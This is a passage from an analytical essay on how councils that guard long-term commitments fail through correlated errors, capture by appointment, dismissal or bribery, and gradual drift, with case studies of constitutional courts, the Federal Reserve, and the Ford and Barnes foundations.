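$$\sum_{j=m}^{9}\binom{9}{j}\,0.2^{\,j}\,0.8^{\,9-j}.$$

If the commitment should end, the council wrongly keeps it whenever more than $9-m$ members err. The last column of the table adds a 5% chance, when the commitment should stand, that one misleading argument for release reaches the whole council and sways each member with probability 0.9. All the numbers are illustrative.

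| Votes needed to release | Wrongful release, independent errors | Wrongful retention, independent errors | Wrongful release with the shared argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.31% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 26% | 4.8% |
| 8 of 9 | 0.002% | 56% | 3.9% |
| 9 of 9 | under 0.001% | 87% | 1.9% |

When the custodians' errors are independent, raising the votes needed for release from five to seven makes wrongful release about sixty times rarer and wrongful retention thirteen times more common. If the commitment is equally likely to deserve keeping or lifting, the change is worthwhile only when wrongful release is at least about thirteen times as bad as wrongful retention. If a shared argument can sway the custodians, the same change reduces wrongful release by less than a third.

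### When custodians make the same mistake

The case for a large council goes back to the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. If voters are independent, equally reliable and each more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. In the example, one custodian is right 80% of the time, while a majority of nine is right 98% of the time, because wrong votes rarely outnumber correct ones.

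The weak assumption in the Condorcet jury theorem is that voters judge independently. Custodians who vote in secret and never speak to one another have still read the same evidence and often learned the same concepts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. When the evidence misleads one of them, it probably misleads the others. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, FreeeSpeech, and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1992) extends the theorem to voters whose judgements are correlated and shows that a majority still does better than its average member if the average correlation is low enough.

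A small correlation can do a lot of damage. If each of $n$ custodians errs with probability $e$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the share of wrong votes has variance

$$\frac{e(1-e)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

By this measure, $n$ custodians are only as steady as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. The shared argument in the example produces a correlation of only about 0.13, but this makes nine custodians as steady as 4.4 independent ones, and adding more members could not raise that figure above 7.7.

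The argument also raises each member's average error rate from 20% to 23.5%, but that explains little of the harm. Nine independent custodians with the higher rate would wrongly release 0.09% of the time under a seven-vote rule, compared with 4.8% for this council. Tripling the council to 27 and requiring 21 votes gives 4.9%, and even an infinitely large council would fail almost every time the argument appeared. Choosing nine members with more varied backgrounds, so that the argument sways each with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9, lowers the rate to 0.5%. Dietrich and List make the general point in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*: jurors' votes are often connected by the evidence they share, so a bigger jury cannot be more reliable than that evidence.

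The theorem also implies that adding members makes a majority vote less reliable when each member is wrong more often than right, which can happen even to sensible people. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a climate panel asked whether temperatures will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. Its members will usually answer no, even when the true answer is yes, because such a specific claim is hard to believe. "Humanity has now reflected for long enough" may be a similar claim. If each custodian recognised the right moment only 40% of the time, a seven-vote rule would miss it 97% of the time.

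A high threshold can also make individual members less careful. Under a seven-vote rule, a custodian's vote matters only if exactly six of the other eight favour release. If all eight have voted honestly and are each right 80% of the time, their votes alone make release 256 times more likely to be correct than not, starting from even odds. The custodian's own doubts reduce that only to 64 times, so someone who cares only about the result should vote for release despite them. If everyone reasoned like this, the votes would carry no information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to doubt that many people do, since voters may not be calculating enough and often want to express what they think. Members also have less reason to vote against their own judgement if the council discusses the question first.

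### Waiting, and asking again

A waiting period gives other people time to notice a mistake. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the root key's operators generated the latest key in April 2024, published it in January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. ICANN says that computers that update automatically must watch a new key for 30 days before they trust it. The first key change was due in October 2017 but went ahead only in 2018, after puzzling signals about which computers had the new key (Verisign, 2026).

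Custodians can use delay in a similar way by voting twice. If release requires five of nine votes on two occasions a year apart, and members' mistakes in the two votes are independent, wrongful release falls to 0.04%. That is almost as low as with a single seven-vote decision, while wrongful retention is only 3.9% instead of 26%. Adding the shared argument raises wrongful release to about 0.13% if someone has exposed the argument by the second vote, but to 5% if it still persuades everyone. Delay therefore works well against arguments that depend on urgency or surprise, but is nearly useless against one that nobody can refute.

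Repeated requests have the opposite effect, because a single yes ends the commitment and custodians can be asked again after a no. Over twenty annual votes, a five-vote rule with independent errors would produce a wrongful release 33% of the time, and a seven-vote rule only 0.6%. Repetition also makes the seven-vote rule less rigid, since the chance of wrongly refusing three years in a row is under 2%. But if each year brings a new 5% chance of a misleading argument that sways the custodians together, the seven-vote rule produces a wrongful release 62% of the time over twenty years. Custodians who face repeated requests therefore need a limit on how often anyone may ask, or a rule that each new request must rest on new evidence.

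### Whether to publish reasons

German constitutional judges give written reasons and may publish dissents, while the Court of Justice of the European Union issues a single judgment without dissents. Its judges serve renewable six-year terms, so a government that could see how its judge had voted might decline to renew the appointment. Publishing votes would also let anyone who bribed a custodian confirm how the custodian voted. Publication is less risky for a council whose members cannot serve again, but the council still has to consider bribes and threats.

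Custodians' written reasons can expose correlated errors that a vote count would hide. If seven custodians write separately and all rely on the same argument, readers can see that the seven votes amount to little more than one and concentrate on testing that argument. A custodian who may answer only yes or no, as in some proposals for a last judge of moral reflection, gives readers no argument to test. Discussion usually improves people's judgement, but it also spreads bad arguments and can set off cascades in which members follow whoever spoke first. Custodians could write down their views before and after they meet and publish both, so that outsiders could see which arguments had changed whose mind.

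## Capture: controlling the custodians through appointment, removal and reward

Voting thresholds and waiting periods protect a commitment only while the custodians vote on their own judgement. A party that wants a release may find it easier to choose the voters than to persuade them. It can add seats and fill them, replace existing members, threaten members with dismissal, or pay them. Much of the evidence comes from courts that guard limits on presidential terms, where the president who wants a release often has some power over the judges who can grant it.

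### Adding seats

In 1990 Argentina's Congress enlarged the Supreme Court from five judges to nine, and President Carlos Menem filled the new seats with allies. In 2004 supporters of President Hugo Chávez in Venezuela's National Assembly raised the number of Supreme Tribunal judges from 20 to 32. Adding seats let both governments get a majority without having to dismiss any judges.

The number of seats a party must add to win release depends on how the founders wrote the voting rule. Suppose three of nine custodians already favour release. Adding four allies gives the party seven votes out of thirteen, which is enough if the rule requires either a simple majority or "seven votes". If the rule requires seven-ninths of the members, the party must add eighteen allies to reach 21 out of 27. Founders should therefore define a supermajority as a fraction of the members. They should also prevent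 a bare majority from changing the size of the body, as Germany did in 2024.

A plan to add seats to a court may influence its rulings even if the plan is never enacted. In February 1937 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress for up to six more US Supreme Court justices, after the court had struck down much of the New Deal. The Senate shelved the bill that July, but by then the court had begun to uphold Roosevelt's laws. Historians still argue about whether the threat caused the change. Justice Owen Roberts cast the best-known switched vote in private before Roosevelt announced the plan, so the plan can't explain that vote.

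### Replacing the members

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Mila Versteeg and colleagues, 2020) examines 234 presidents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of those who reached their term limit tried to stay in power. Roughly two-thirds of these tried to amend the constitution. Others argued that a new constitution had reset the count, installed a loyal stand-in, delayed elections or asked a court to reinterpret the limit. About a third of the attempts failed, mostly because of popular resistance. Courts usually sided with the president, and Colombia's was the main exception.

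In four Latin American countries, the courts themselves lifted bans on re-election. In Nicaragua, a 1995 amendment barred presidents from serving consecutive terms or more than two terms in total. Both limits applied to Daniel Ortega, who lacked the votes in parliament to change them. Ortega's Sandinistas and the Liberals had split the Supreme Court's seats under a pact between their leaders. On 19 October 2009 the court's constitutional chamber met without its Liberal members, who complained that they had been called too late, and Sandinista substitutes took their places. The six judges declared the ban inapplicable, reasoning that it treated the president unequally because other elected officials could run again.

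Honduras had gone further than most countries to protect its ban on presidential re-election. The constitution made the ban unamendable and stripped officials of their posts for proposing to change it. In December 2012 Congress, under its president Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges of the constitutional chamber overnight and appointed replacements. On 22 April 2015, when Hernández was president of the country, the chamber ruled that the ban violated freedom of expression and the right to take part in politics. It relied partly on the American Convention on Human Rights, and in effect held one part of the constitution invalid. Hernández won a disputed second term in 2017.

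Bolivians elected their constitutional judges, but only from a list chosen by a legislature in which President Evo Morales's party held two-thirds of the seats. In the 2011 judicial election, blank and spoiled ballots outnumbered valid ones. In February 2016 voters narrowly rejected an amendment that would have let Morales run for a fourth term. On 28 November 2017 the judges allowed him to run anyway, holding that the right to stand for office under the American Convention on Human Rights overrode the constitution's term limit.

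On its first day, 1 May 2021, El Salvador's new Legislative Assembly dismissed all five judges of the constitutional chamber and swore in replacements that night. President Nayib Bukele's party and its allies held a two-thirds majority. Four months later the new judges allowed Bukele to seek immediate re-election. They reinterpreted an article that disqualifies anyone who was president in the "immediately preceding" period, and argued that voters should be free to keep a president they liked. In 2014 an earlier chamber had interpreted the constitution as requiring a ten-year wait.

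A judge can sincerely believe the human rights argument, and a ruling is not wrong just because an ally appointed the judge. But the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the Convention, advised in 2021 that the treaty contains no right to indefinite re-election. In El Salvador, the accepted meaning of the text changed within months of the judges being replaced, although the text stayed the same. Bolivia's tribunal reversed its support for indefinite re-election in December 2023, after Morales had lost power and fallen out with the new president.

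The Honduran and Salvadoran bans were both supposed to be unamendable. This probably made the courts more attractive targets, because a president who couldn't lawfully amend the bans could still replace the judges who interpreted them.

### Threatening to remove them

Dismissals can disable a body even if nobody fills the empty seats. Peru's Constitutional Tribunal had seven judges and needed six votes to strike down a law. Early in 1997, three of them held that a statute opening the way to a third term for President Alberto Fujimori did not apply to him. Congress dismissed the three in May. The remaining four were too few to strike down any law, and Fujimori ran again in 2000.

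Threatening custodians with removal takes even less effort, because a threat that works never has to be carried out, and dismissing one custodian warns the rest. People with no formal power to remove custodians can also apply this pressure, as OpenAI's employees and investors did when they revolted against its board in 2023.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has seven governors with staggered 14-year terms. If nobody leaves early, a president needs about seven years to choose a majority. The law lets the president remove a governor sooner, but only "for cause". In August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency accused one governor, Lisa Cook, of claiming two homes as her main residence in 2021 to get better mortgages. Less than half an hour after the accusation appeared online, President Donald Trump posted that Cook must resign. Five days later Trump sent a letter dismissing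 Cook, the first time a president had tried to remove a governor in the bank's 111-year history. Cook denies the accusation and sued, arguing that Trump wanted to force interest rates down.

A trial judge blocked the dismissal during the lawsuit, and the government asked the US Supreme Court to lift the block. On 29 June 2026 the court ruled on that request and on a broader case about removal, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). In *Slaughter* it held, by six to three, that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition regulator, without giving a reason. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect such officials. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the constitution gives all executive power to one president, who answers to voters for how subordinates use it, and that an agency is using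 executive power when it writes binding rules, judges violations and sues companies. Roll Call's *Supreme Court stops Trump firing of Fed board member* (2026) lists the election and communications commissions among the other agencies that in effect lost their protection.

Roberts also wrote the opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), which kept Cook in office by five votes to four while the lawsuit continues. The opinion bases the exception for the Federal Reserve on history. Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that the currency became almost worthless, and Roberts describes Congress as tying its own hands when it created a bank outside its control. The president also had little control over the First and Second Banks of the United States, chartered in 1791 and 1816, and appointed only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Roberts concludes that the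 founders wanted to keep politics out of monetary policy, and that the Federal Reserve continues the practice in a more complex economy.

The government did not challenge the law that protects governors, but argued that courts could not review the president's reasons, or that almost any worry about a governor's conduct would count as cause. The majority replied that this would in effect let the president dismiss governors at will. Cause has to meet a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it bears on the job. Judges should ask whether the charge shows that the governor is unfit or merely serves to install a "more congenial" replacement. Otherwise the president could use any past misstep as a pretext for removal, and governors would know this when they voted.

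The justices did not decide whether the mortgage allegations met that standard. Cook won because Trump had not given her an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so.

Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that the protection against removal is itself unconstitutional. He said that the early banks were private corporations that regulated nobody and did not officially set monetary policy, and that the Federal Reserve's designers copied Germany's central bank. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected that the court had stalled the case for nine months and then settled difficult questions that the lower courts had barely considered. Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected to deciding a constitutional question that neither side had raised, and asked of the two rulings, "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" Justice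 Sonia Sotomayor, who voted for Cook but dissented in *Slaughter*, made a similar complaint, asking why only monetary policy should benefit from the founders' caution.

Barrett's question is a good one, and the majority did not really answer it. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority in both cases, so just two of the nine justices fully supported combining a general rule with one exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that other officials may now need a precedent from the founding era to keep their protection. A new federal agency made custodian of some other commitment would have trouble finding one.

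The Supreme Court also left Trump free to try again with proper notice. In October 2026, Trump set up a committee to question Cook at the White House, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Its members are Trump's chief economic adviser and two other Trump appointees, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) dates the hearing to 14 December. Cook's lawyer called it a façade for a decision already made, and the committee has said that it may hold her absence against her. Both sides asked the trial judge to put the lawsuit on hold, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026). The hearing protects Cook much less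 because Trump, her accuser, chose the panel, so her real protection is that a court can still examine his reasons afterwards.

### What pressure on central banks does

Thomas Drechsel (2024), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, used archives to count more than 800 personal contacts between US presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had about 160, and Bill Clinton had six in eight years. Contacts don't always involve pressure, so Drechsel relied on one well-documented episode, in which Nixon pushed the Federal Reserve's chair, Arthur Burns, to loosen monetary policy before the 1972 election. White House tapes recorded some of this pressure. Using a statistical model of the economy, Drechsel assumed that the surge in contacts at that time was mainly a surge in pressure, then traced the effects of such surges.

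Half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, eventually raises prices by about 8% without raising output. Expected inflation rises more than after an ordinary cut in interest rates. The inflation trap predicts this outcome. However, the estimate depends heavily on Nixon and Burns, and a model can only partly separate the effect of pressure from the other causes of inflation in the early 1970s.

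In *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, Carola Binder (2021) used analysts' reports to identify political pressure on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. On average, about a tenth of the banks were reported to be under pressure at any one time, nearly always to loosen policy. Legal independence was a weak predictor of which banks faced pressure. Pressure was associated with higher inflation, though this may be partly because governments press their central banks when the economy is already in trouble.

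Turkey is the extreme case. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who holds that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. He dismissed the third, Naci Ağbal, two days after a large rate rise. Later in 2021 the bank cut rates while inflation was rising, and official inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Global energy prices contributed, but few other countries came close to that figure.

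### Paying for votes

In the 1990s Peru's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed judges, politicians and the press on President Fujimori's behalf and kept receipts for the bribes. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, John McMillan and Pablo Zoido (2004) found that Montesinos paid the owner of a television channel about a hundred times what he paid a judge or politician. They explain that he needed only enough judges and politicians for a majority, whereas a single unbribed channel could expose the scheme.

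Ernesto Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2007) showed that votes on a committee can be even cheaper to buy. An outsider who can pay more for a decisive vote than for other votes can control the result for almost nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that five custodians decide by majority and that each would lose 10 from a wrongful release. The briber promises each member 11 for a yes vote that proves decisive and 0.1 for any other yes vote.

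| Yes votes among the other four | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 (the commitment stands either way) | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 (this vote decides) | 0 | 11 − 10 = 1 |
| 3 or 4 (release happens either way) | −10 | −9.9 |

Voting yes is better in every row, so each member votes yes whatever the others do. When all five vote yes, no single vote changes the outcome, and the briber pays 0.5 in total for a release that costs the members 50. They would all be better off if they agreed to refuse, but each would then gain by breaking the agreement.

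Raising the threshold to four votes out of five leaves the bill at 0.5, because five yes votes are still one more than necessary. The only change is that the briber must convince members it could pay 44 if exactly four voted yes, instead of 33 if exactly three did. Under unanimity every yes vote is decisive, and the bill jumps to 55. However, unanimity makes wrongful retention more frequent. It also helps anyone who profits from keeping the commitment in force, who then needs to bribe only one member.

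A secret ballot makes bribery harder because the briber can't tell which members voted yes. If the briber learns only the number of yes votes, it has to pay every member the same amount, based on that number. To make voting yes the better choice however the others vote, that amount must rise by more than 10 when the number of yes votes goes from two to three, so five yes votes cost more than 50. However, secrecy also keeps the public from identifying a captured member, and custodians who publish signed reasons can't keep their votes secret. A council should probably vote in secret if bribery is its main danger, but published reasons matter more if it is more likely to be persuaded by a bad argument.

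The model makes bribery look easier than it usually is. Nobody can sue over an unpaid bribe, so members have to trust the briber to pay. A government known for rewarding its allies with ambassadorships and directorships can earn that trust, which is a good reason to bar custodians from such jobs for some years after they leave. The model also treats members as caring only about the outcome. If each member felt a loss of 2 from voting for something they thought wrong, the briber would have to pay more than 2 for every yes vote, and the total cost would rise from 0.5 to over 10.

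### Custodians who held out

Colombia's Constitutional Court had allowed President Álvaro Uribe a second term in 2005. On 26 February 2010 it voted seven to two against allowing a referendum on a third, though Uribe was very popular. The judges found that the campaign had broken spending rules and that Congress had broken its own procedures. They also held that Colombia's system of checks depended on presidents leaving office. A president with twelve years in office could choose most of the people meant to check his power, including the central bank's board.

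The court's design helped, because the president, the Supreme Court and the Council of State each draw up the shortlists for three of its nine seats, the Senate elects from those lists, and judges serve a single term of eight years. Politics also helped, because Uribe's term was nearly over and allies wanted the presidency for themselves. Gretchen Helmke's *The Logic of Strategic Defection* (2002) found a similar effect in Argentina's Supreme Court from 1976 to 1995. Judges ruled against the government more often once it looked likely to lose power, even if it had appointed them. Judges seem to feel less grateful to a patron, and less afraid of him, when he is about to leave office.

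In 2009 the Constitutional Court of Niger ruled against President Mamadou Tandja's plan for a referendum on staying in office. Tandja dissolved the court, appointed another and held the referendum. He remained in power until the army staged a coup in February 2010. Nobody with power was willing to enforce the original court's ruling in time.

Central banks have also depended on allies. In 1997 the German government wanted to revalue the Bundesbank's gold and use the paper profit to help Germany qualify for the euro. The Bundesbank objected in public, newspapers and voters took its side, and the government gave up the plan for that year. The Second Bank of the United States had more formal independence from the president than the Federal Reserve has now, but far less public support. Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832 and campaigned against it, saying it favored the rich.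 He won re-election easily, and the bank lost its federal charter four years later.

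## Drift: custodians who change without being pushed

A custodian can end up guarding something different from what the founders handed over, even if nobody has bribed, threatened or replaced it. Members may change their minds while they serve, their successors may think differently, or everyone may come to read the same words in a new way. This drift is hard to notice because no one does anything obviously wrong.

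### Members who change their minds

When President George W. Bush nominated Harriet Miers to the US Supreme Court in 2005, he promised that she would have the same philosophy in twenty years. Most commentators assume that justices' philosophies stay the same. *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2007) tested this assumption on the 26 justices who had served at least ten terms since 1937.

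The method gives each justice a position on a left-right scale for each term, and gives each case a dividing line on the same scale. Justices to the right of the line probably cast a conservative vote. A statistical model estimates the positions and the lines together from the record of who voted which way. Counting liberal and conservative votes would not have worked, because the cases change every year, and a justice who starts siding with defendants more often may be hearing stronger appeals. Overlapping careers make it possible to compare justices from different decades. Earl Warren never sat with Antonin Scalia, for example, but William Brennan sat with both.

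Of the 26 justices, 22 drifted, 12 to the left, seven to the right and three in both directions. Nearly all showed a measurable change in their voting between their first term and their tenth. Newspaper editorials written before a justice's appointment predicted voting in the first term well, but the typical error was 37% larger by the tenth. These justices served for 21 years on average, so many spent half their careers voting somewhat differently from how they had voted when they joined the Court.

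Drift matters most in the member who casts the deciding vote. Scalia moved right, but he started so far right that the move probably changed few of his votes. Sandra Day O'Connor moved left less than some colleagues did, but she often held the middle position. Epstein and colleagues estimate that without this move she would probably not have cast the fifth vote that upheld a law school's affirmative action programme in 2003. On a council that needs seven of nine votes for a release, the third most reluctant member casts the deciding vote, so that member's drift matters most.

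Some of this drift may have been a response to mild pressure. Chief Justice Warren Burger's most liberal terms came under President Carter and his most conservative ones under President Reagan, and researchers suspect that other justices also adapted to whoever was in office. The study also measures only how far justices moved relative to one another. If all of them had moved the same distance in the same direction, the shift would appear in the model as a change in the cases.

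### Successors who differ

Many charities and private trusts have self-electing boards, whose remaining members fill each vacancy. This keeps outsiders from choosing the custodians, but it doesn't keep the board's outlook fixed. (Some of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has such a board, have already left.)

Suppose each generation of trustees takes 95% of its outlook from its predecessors and the rest from the society around it. After $n$ generations, the founders' share of the board's outlook is $0.95^n$. This share falls below half after fourteen generations and to 36% after twenty, or 240 years if each generation serves for twelve years. No generation would see much difference between itself and the one before. The table gives the founders' share for other hypothetical rates.

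| Share each generation keeps | After 10 generations | After 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 1% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

Choosing like-minded successors moves a board down the table, and the effect is large. But trustees compare candidates with themselves, not with founders they never met. Once the founders' share has fallen to half, a careful board will preserve the other half as faithfully as the founders' half. A like-minded board also has fewer members likely to object, and its members' errors are more closely correlated.

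The best-known complaint about this process came from Henry Ford II, whose father Edsel had started the Ford Foundation in 1936. Ford resigned from its board in December 1976, though many accounts say 1977 because newspapers reported it only in January. In his letter, he complained that the staff had forgotten the foundation was "a creature of capitalism", according to Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords*. In a 1973 interview, he had traced the family's loss of control to the enlargement of the board, a decision he had supported.

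In *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation*, Fleishman (2018) replies that the foundation could not have departed from its donors' intent because they never stated one. The charter, which Ford and Walker quote in *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended*, specified only "scientific, educational, and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare". Henry Ford II himself had appointed the committee that wrote the foundation's mission. This defence of the trustees seems right, but founders can also take it as a warning. The industrialist John Olin did so, and told his trustees to spend everything within their working lives. His foundation stopped making grants in 2005.

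The interpretation of Ford's letter also drifted. Ford had urged the foundation to "strengthen and improve" the economic system that paid for it. In 2015 the foundation's president, Darren Walker, cited those words to support a programme against inequality, arguing that capitalism needed a stronger safety net.

### The Barnes Foundation

Albert Barnes, who made a fortune from an antiseptic, left much more precise instructions. In 1922 he set up a foundation to teach art in the Philadelphia suburb of Lower Merion. Its collection came to include 181 Renoirs and 69 Cézannes. The trustees could not buy pictures after his death, and the paintings had to stay in "exactly the places" where they hung when Barnes and his wife died. ArtsJournal's *Albert Barnes' Shaken Foundation* (2023) quotes the ban on lending or selling them. Barnes, who had feuded for years with Philadelphia's art establishment,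 let Lincoln University, a historically black institution, nominate four of the five trustees.

He died in 1951. Lawsuits and his own restrictions on investment wore down the endowment, and in September 2002 the trustees asked a county court to let them move the gallery to central Philadelphia. Three charitable foundations had offered to help raise $150 million if the court approved the move and a fifteen-member board. Lincoln would still have named only four members, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *Bid to Move Famed Art Collection Might Be Called Off*. The university objected until the state's governor promised it more funding, which looks more like capture than drift.

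Pennsylvania courts let trustees depart from a founder's terms if, because of unforeseen circumstances, obeying them would defeat or substantially impair the trust's purpose. In January 2004 Judge Stanley Ott approved a larger board for the Barnes Foundation but wanted proof that moving its gallery was necessary. On 13 December, after six days of hearings, he approved the move as the "least drastic modification necessary" to save the foundation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004) reports that Ott still had serious doubts about the fundraising plan.

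Goldman, who lived an eighth of a mile from the proposed site and wanted the move, concluded in *Just What the Doctor Ordered* that Barnes would almost certainly have resisted it. Barnes had chosen the existing site, which included an arboretum that could not be moved. He disliked the kind of people who were paying for the rescue, and he had tried to limit the number of visitors, which the move was meant to increase. The trustees also owned an unused country estate worth about $16 million and art in storage that they could have sold. They would probably never have asked to leave if the donors had not made it a condition.

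Defenders of the move point out that Barnes said the foundation's purpose was education and the appreciation of art, which a bankrupt gallery could not serve. Ott found that selling the estate and the stored art would not stop the losses. Barnes had never expressly forbidden a move, and he had provided that if the trust became impossible to run, its property should go to an institution in "Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, or its suburbs". The new gallery would keep his arrangements, in which the paintings hang beside tools and other objects to bring out resemblances.

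That last argument depends on reading "exactly the places" to mean places relative to one another, as the trustees and the court did. An appeal court had made a similar interpretation in 1996, when it decided that Barnes's ban on "society functions" such as receptions, dinners and banquets did not cover fundraising events. Earlier rulings had also allowed a higher entrance fee, more opening days and a world tour of paintings. In July 2023 the court allowed the foundation to lend works and move them temporarily within the building, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What you need to know about changes to the Barnes Foundation* (2023).

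"Betrayal" seems too strong a word for the 2004 decision on its own, because the judge had good evidence that the foundation was running out of money. But the trustees kept Barnes's purpose by giving up most of what he had bound them to do, and each exception made the next look smaller. A founder who wanted the particular restrictions, not just the general aim behind them, would have reason to feel betrayed by the whole series of exceptions.

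### Telling drift from learning

Justice Harry Blackmun dissented in 1972 when the Supreme Court struck down the death penalty laws then in force. In 1994 he wrote that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death". Blackmun once told a reporter that he was no more liberal than before and that the court had moved instead. He also said he would be disappointed in a justice who didn't grow on the job. Both remarks may have been sincere. People judge their old opinions by their new ones, so nearly every change of mind looks like progress to the person who made it.

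A change in a custodian's views is sometimes progress. A trustee appointed in 1800 who came to reject slavery had learned something, though the change would count as drift under a strict test of loyalty to the founders. A custodian can't tell whether a change is progress by asking whether its new view seems better than the old one, because the new view will almost always seem better.

One useful test is whether the earlier custodian would have accepted the reason for the change. One of the Barnes rulings passes easily. Barnes had closed the gallery in July and August because, as he explained in a 1946 letter, even expensive air conditioning could not protect the paintings from the summer heat and damp. The foundation installed a modern climate system in the 1990s, and in 1998 Ott let the gallery open in summer. Barnes would very probably have agreed. The test is less useful for moral learning,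 which sometimes changes what people accept as a reason. A slaveholder in 1800 might have rejected every argument that later persuaded his grandchildren.

Another clue to whether custodians are learning is whether those who see the same evidence move closer together. In the 1990s O'Connor and David Souter moved left while Scalia, hearing the same cases, moved right. That doesn't look much like a group discovering the right answer, though people with different principles can learn different things from the same case. Agreement wouldn't prove much either, because council members who all move the same way may be learning or following the fashion of their time.

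Drift is especially awkward for a long reflection, which is supposed to change people's values. Custodians who keep the founders' values may reject any conclusion that would have surprised the founders, while custodians who change along with everyone else may approve whatever the reflection produces.

### The dead hand

The objection to an unchanging custodian is that it gives the dead control over the living. Lawyers call this the "dead hand" when past owners control property that living people need. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that every constitution should expire after nineteen years. Judges have some sympathy with this view. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A lawyerly assessment of breaking Barnes' trust* (2010) observes that they regularly drop restrictions that no longer make sense and often replace them with terms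 that would have appalled the donor.

The usual reply is that binding exists to let an earlier decision override a later one. Ulysses would have gained nothing from a crew who came to agree, as the singing got louder, that he should be released. Custodians who may drop a commitment whenever current opinion turns against it give no protection against a change of opinion, which may be what the founders feared.

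The reply works well for people who bound themselves and fear a temptation they can describe. It is weaker when the founders bound others, and weaker still when the founders were wrong. Proposals for a last judge directly raise the larger question of whether earlier people should be able to bind later ones at all. A partial compromise is to let custodians revise their view of the facts but not the test for release, much as a central bank may choose its methods but not its target. This gives much less guidance when the test is itself a moral judgement.

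### Slowing it down

Fixed terms limit how far any one member can drift in office. Epstein and colleagues say that changing preferences would be less of a concern if justices served ten one-year terms or fewer. But many justices had already drifted by then, and Germany's constitutional judges serve longer, for twelve years. Fixed terms work best when outsiders choose each new member, because a member who has drifted then leaves without choosing a successor. On a board that elects its own members, fixed terms can make drift worse. In the earlier example, cutting terms from 24 years to twelve would reduce the founders' share after 240 years from 60% to 36%.

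A written statement of purpose gives new members something to consult besides their predecessors. Suppose each generation takes 90% of its outlook from the previous one, 5% from society and 5% directly from the founding documents. The founders' share of the outlook is then 56% after twenty generations and never falls below half. This assumes that each generation finds the same meaning in the documents, and the trustees of the Barnes Foundation did not. The Ford charter was too vague to restrain anyone, while Barnes's terms were so specific that the trustees came to see them as obstacles. Barnes's 1946 letter was more useful than either because it gave a reason, and a later court could check whether that reason still applied.

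Outside review should catch changes that members cannot see in themselves, but the reviewer has to be willing to object. Pennsylvania's attorney general had the duty to test the case for moving the Barnes Foundation's gallery. Judge Ott complained that the office instead sat beside the foundation's lawyers "cheering on its witnesses", leaving him to ask the hard questions. The only opponents at the hearings were three students, who had no right to appeal. They and their lawyers spent about $30,000, while the foundation spent at least $1.5 million. Ott later refused to reopen the case because the new challengers lacked legal standing, according to ArtsJournal's *Judge Ott Declines to Reopen Barnes Case* (2008). A review needs a paid opponent with the right to appeal, and it should compare each proposal with the original terms as well as with the last exception.

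Reviewers who live in the same society as the custodians will probably drift in the same direction. A council could partly address this with a fixed set of imaginary cases. The founders would record their decision and reasoning for each case, and every new group of members would decide the same cases before seeing the founders' answers. Because the cases never change, comparing the answers would reveal a shift shared by the whole council. The shift could be either drift or learning, but the members would have to explain it. The council would need to keep the cases secret from candidates, who could otherwise learn the expected answers.

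## Targeted persuasion of a small body

A party that cannot appoint, dismiss or pay custodians can still try to convince them that the commitment ought to end. This is easier when the body is small. With nine custodians and a seven-vote rule, a persuader has to win over only seven people, whose careers, speeches and past opinions are on record. If the custodians publish their reasons, the persuader can also see which arguments have persuaded which members. And if a release is final, the persuader can fail many times and still end the commitment by succeeding once.

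### Asking until the answer is yes

Suppose each petition has probability $p$ of wrongly persuading the council, whatever happened to earlier petitions. The chance that at least one of $n$ petitions succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Limiting how often anyone may petition the council greatly reduces the risk that it will be fooled. For illustration, if the council hears one petition a year and has a 1% chance of being fooled each time, the chance that it is fooled at least once in a century is about 63%. To keep that risk below 5%, its chance of being fooled by each petition would have to be no more than about 1 in 2,000.

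| Petitions allowed | Number in a century | Chance of at least one wrongful release at 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 100 | 63% |
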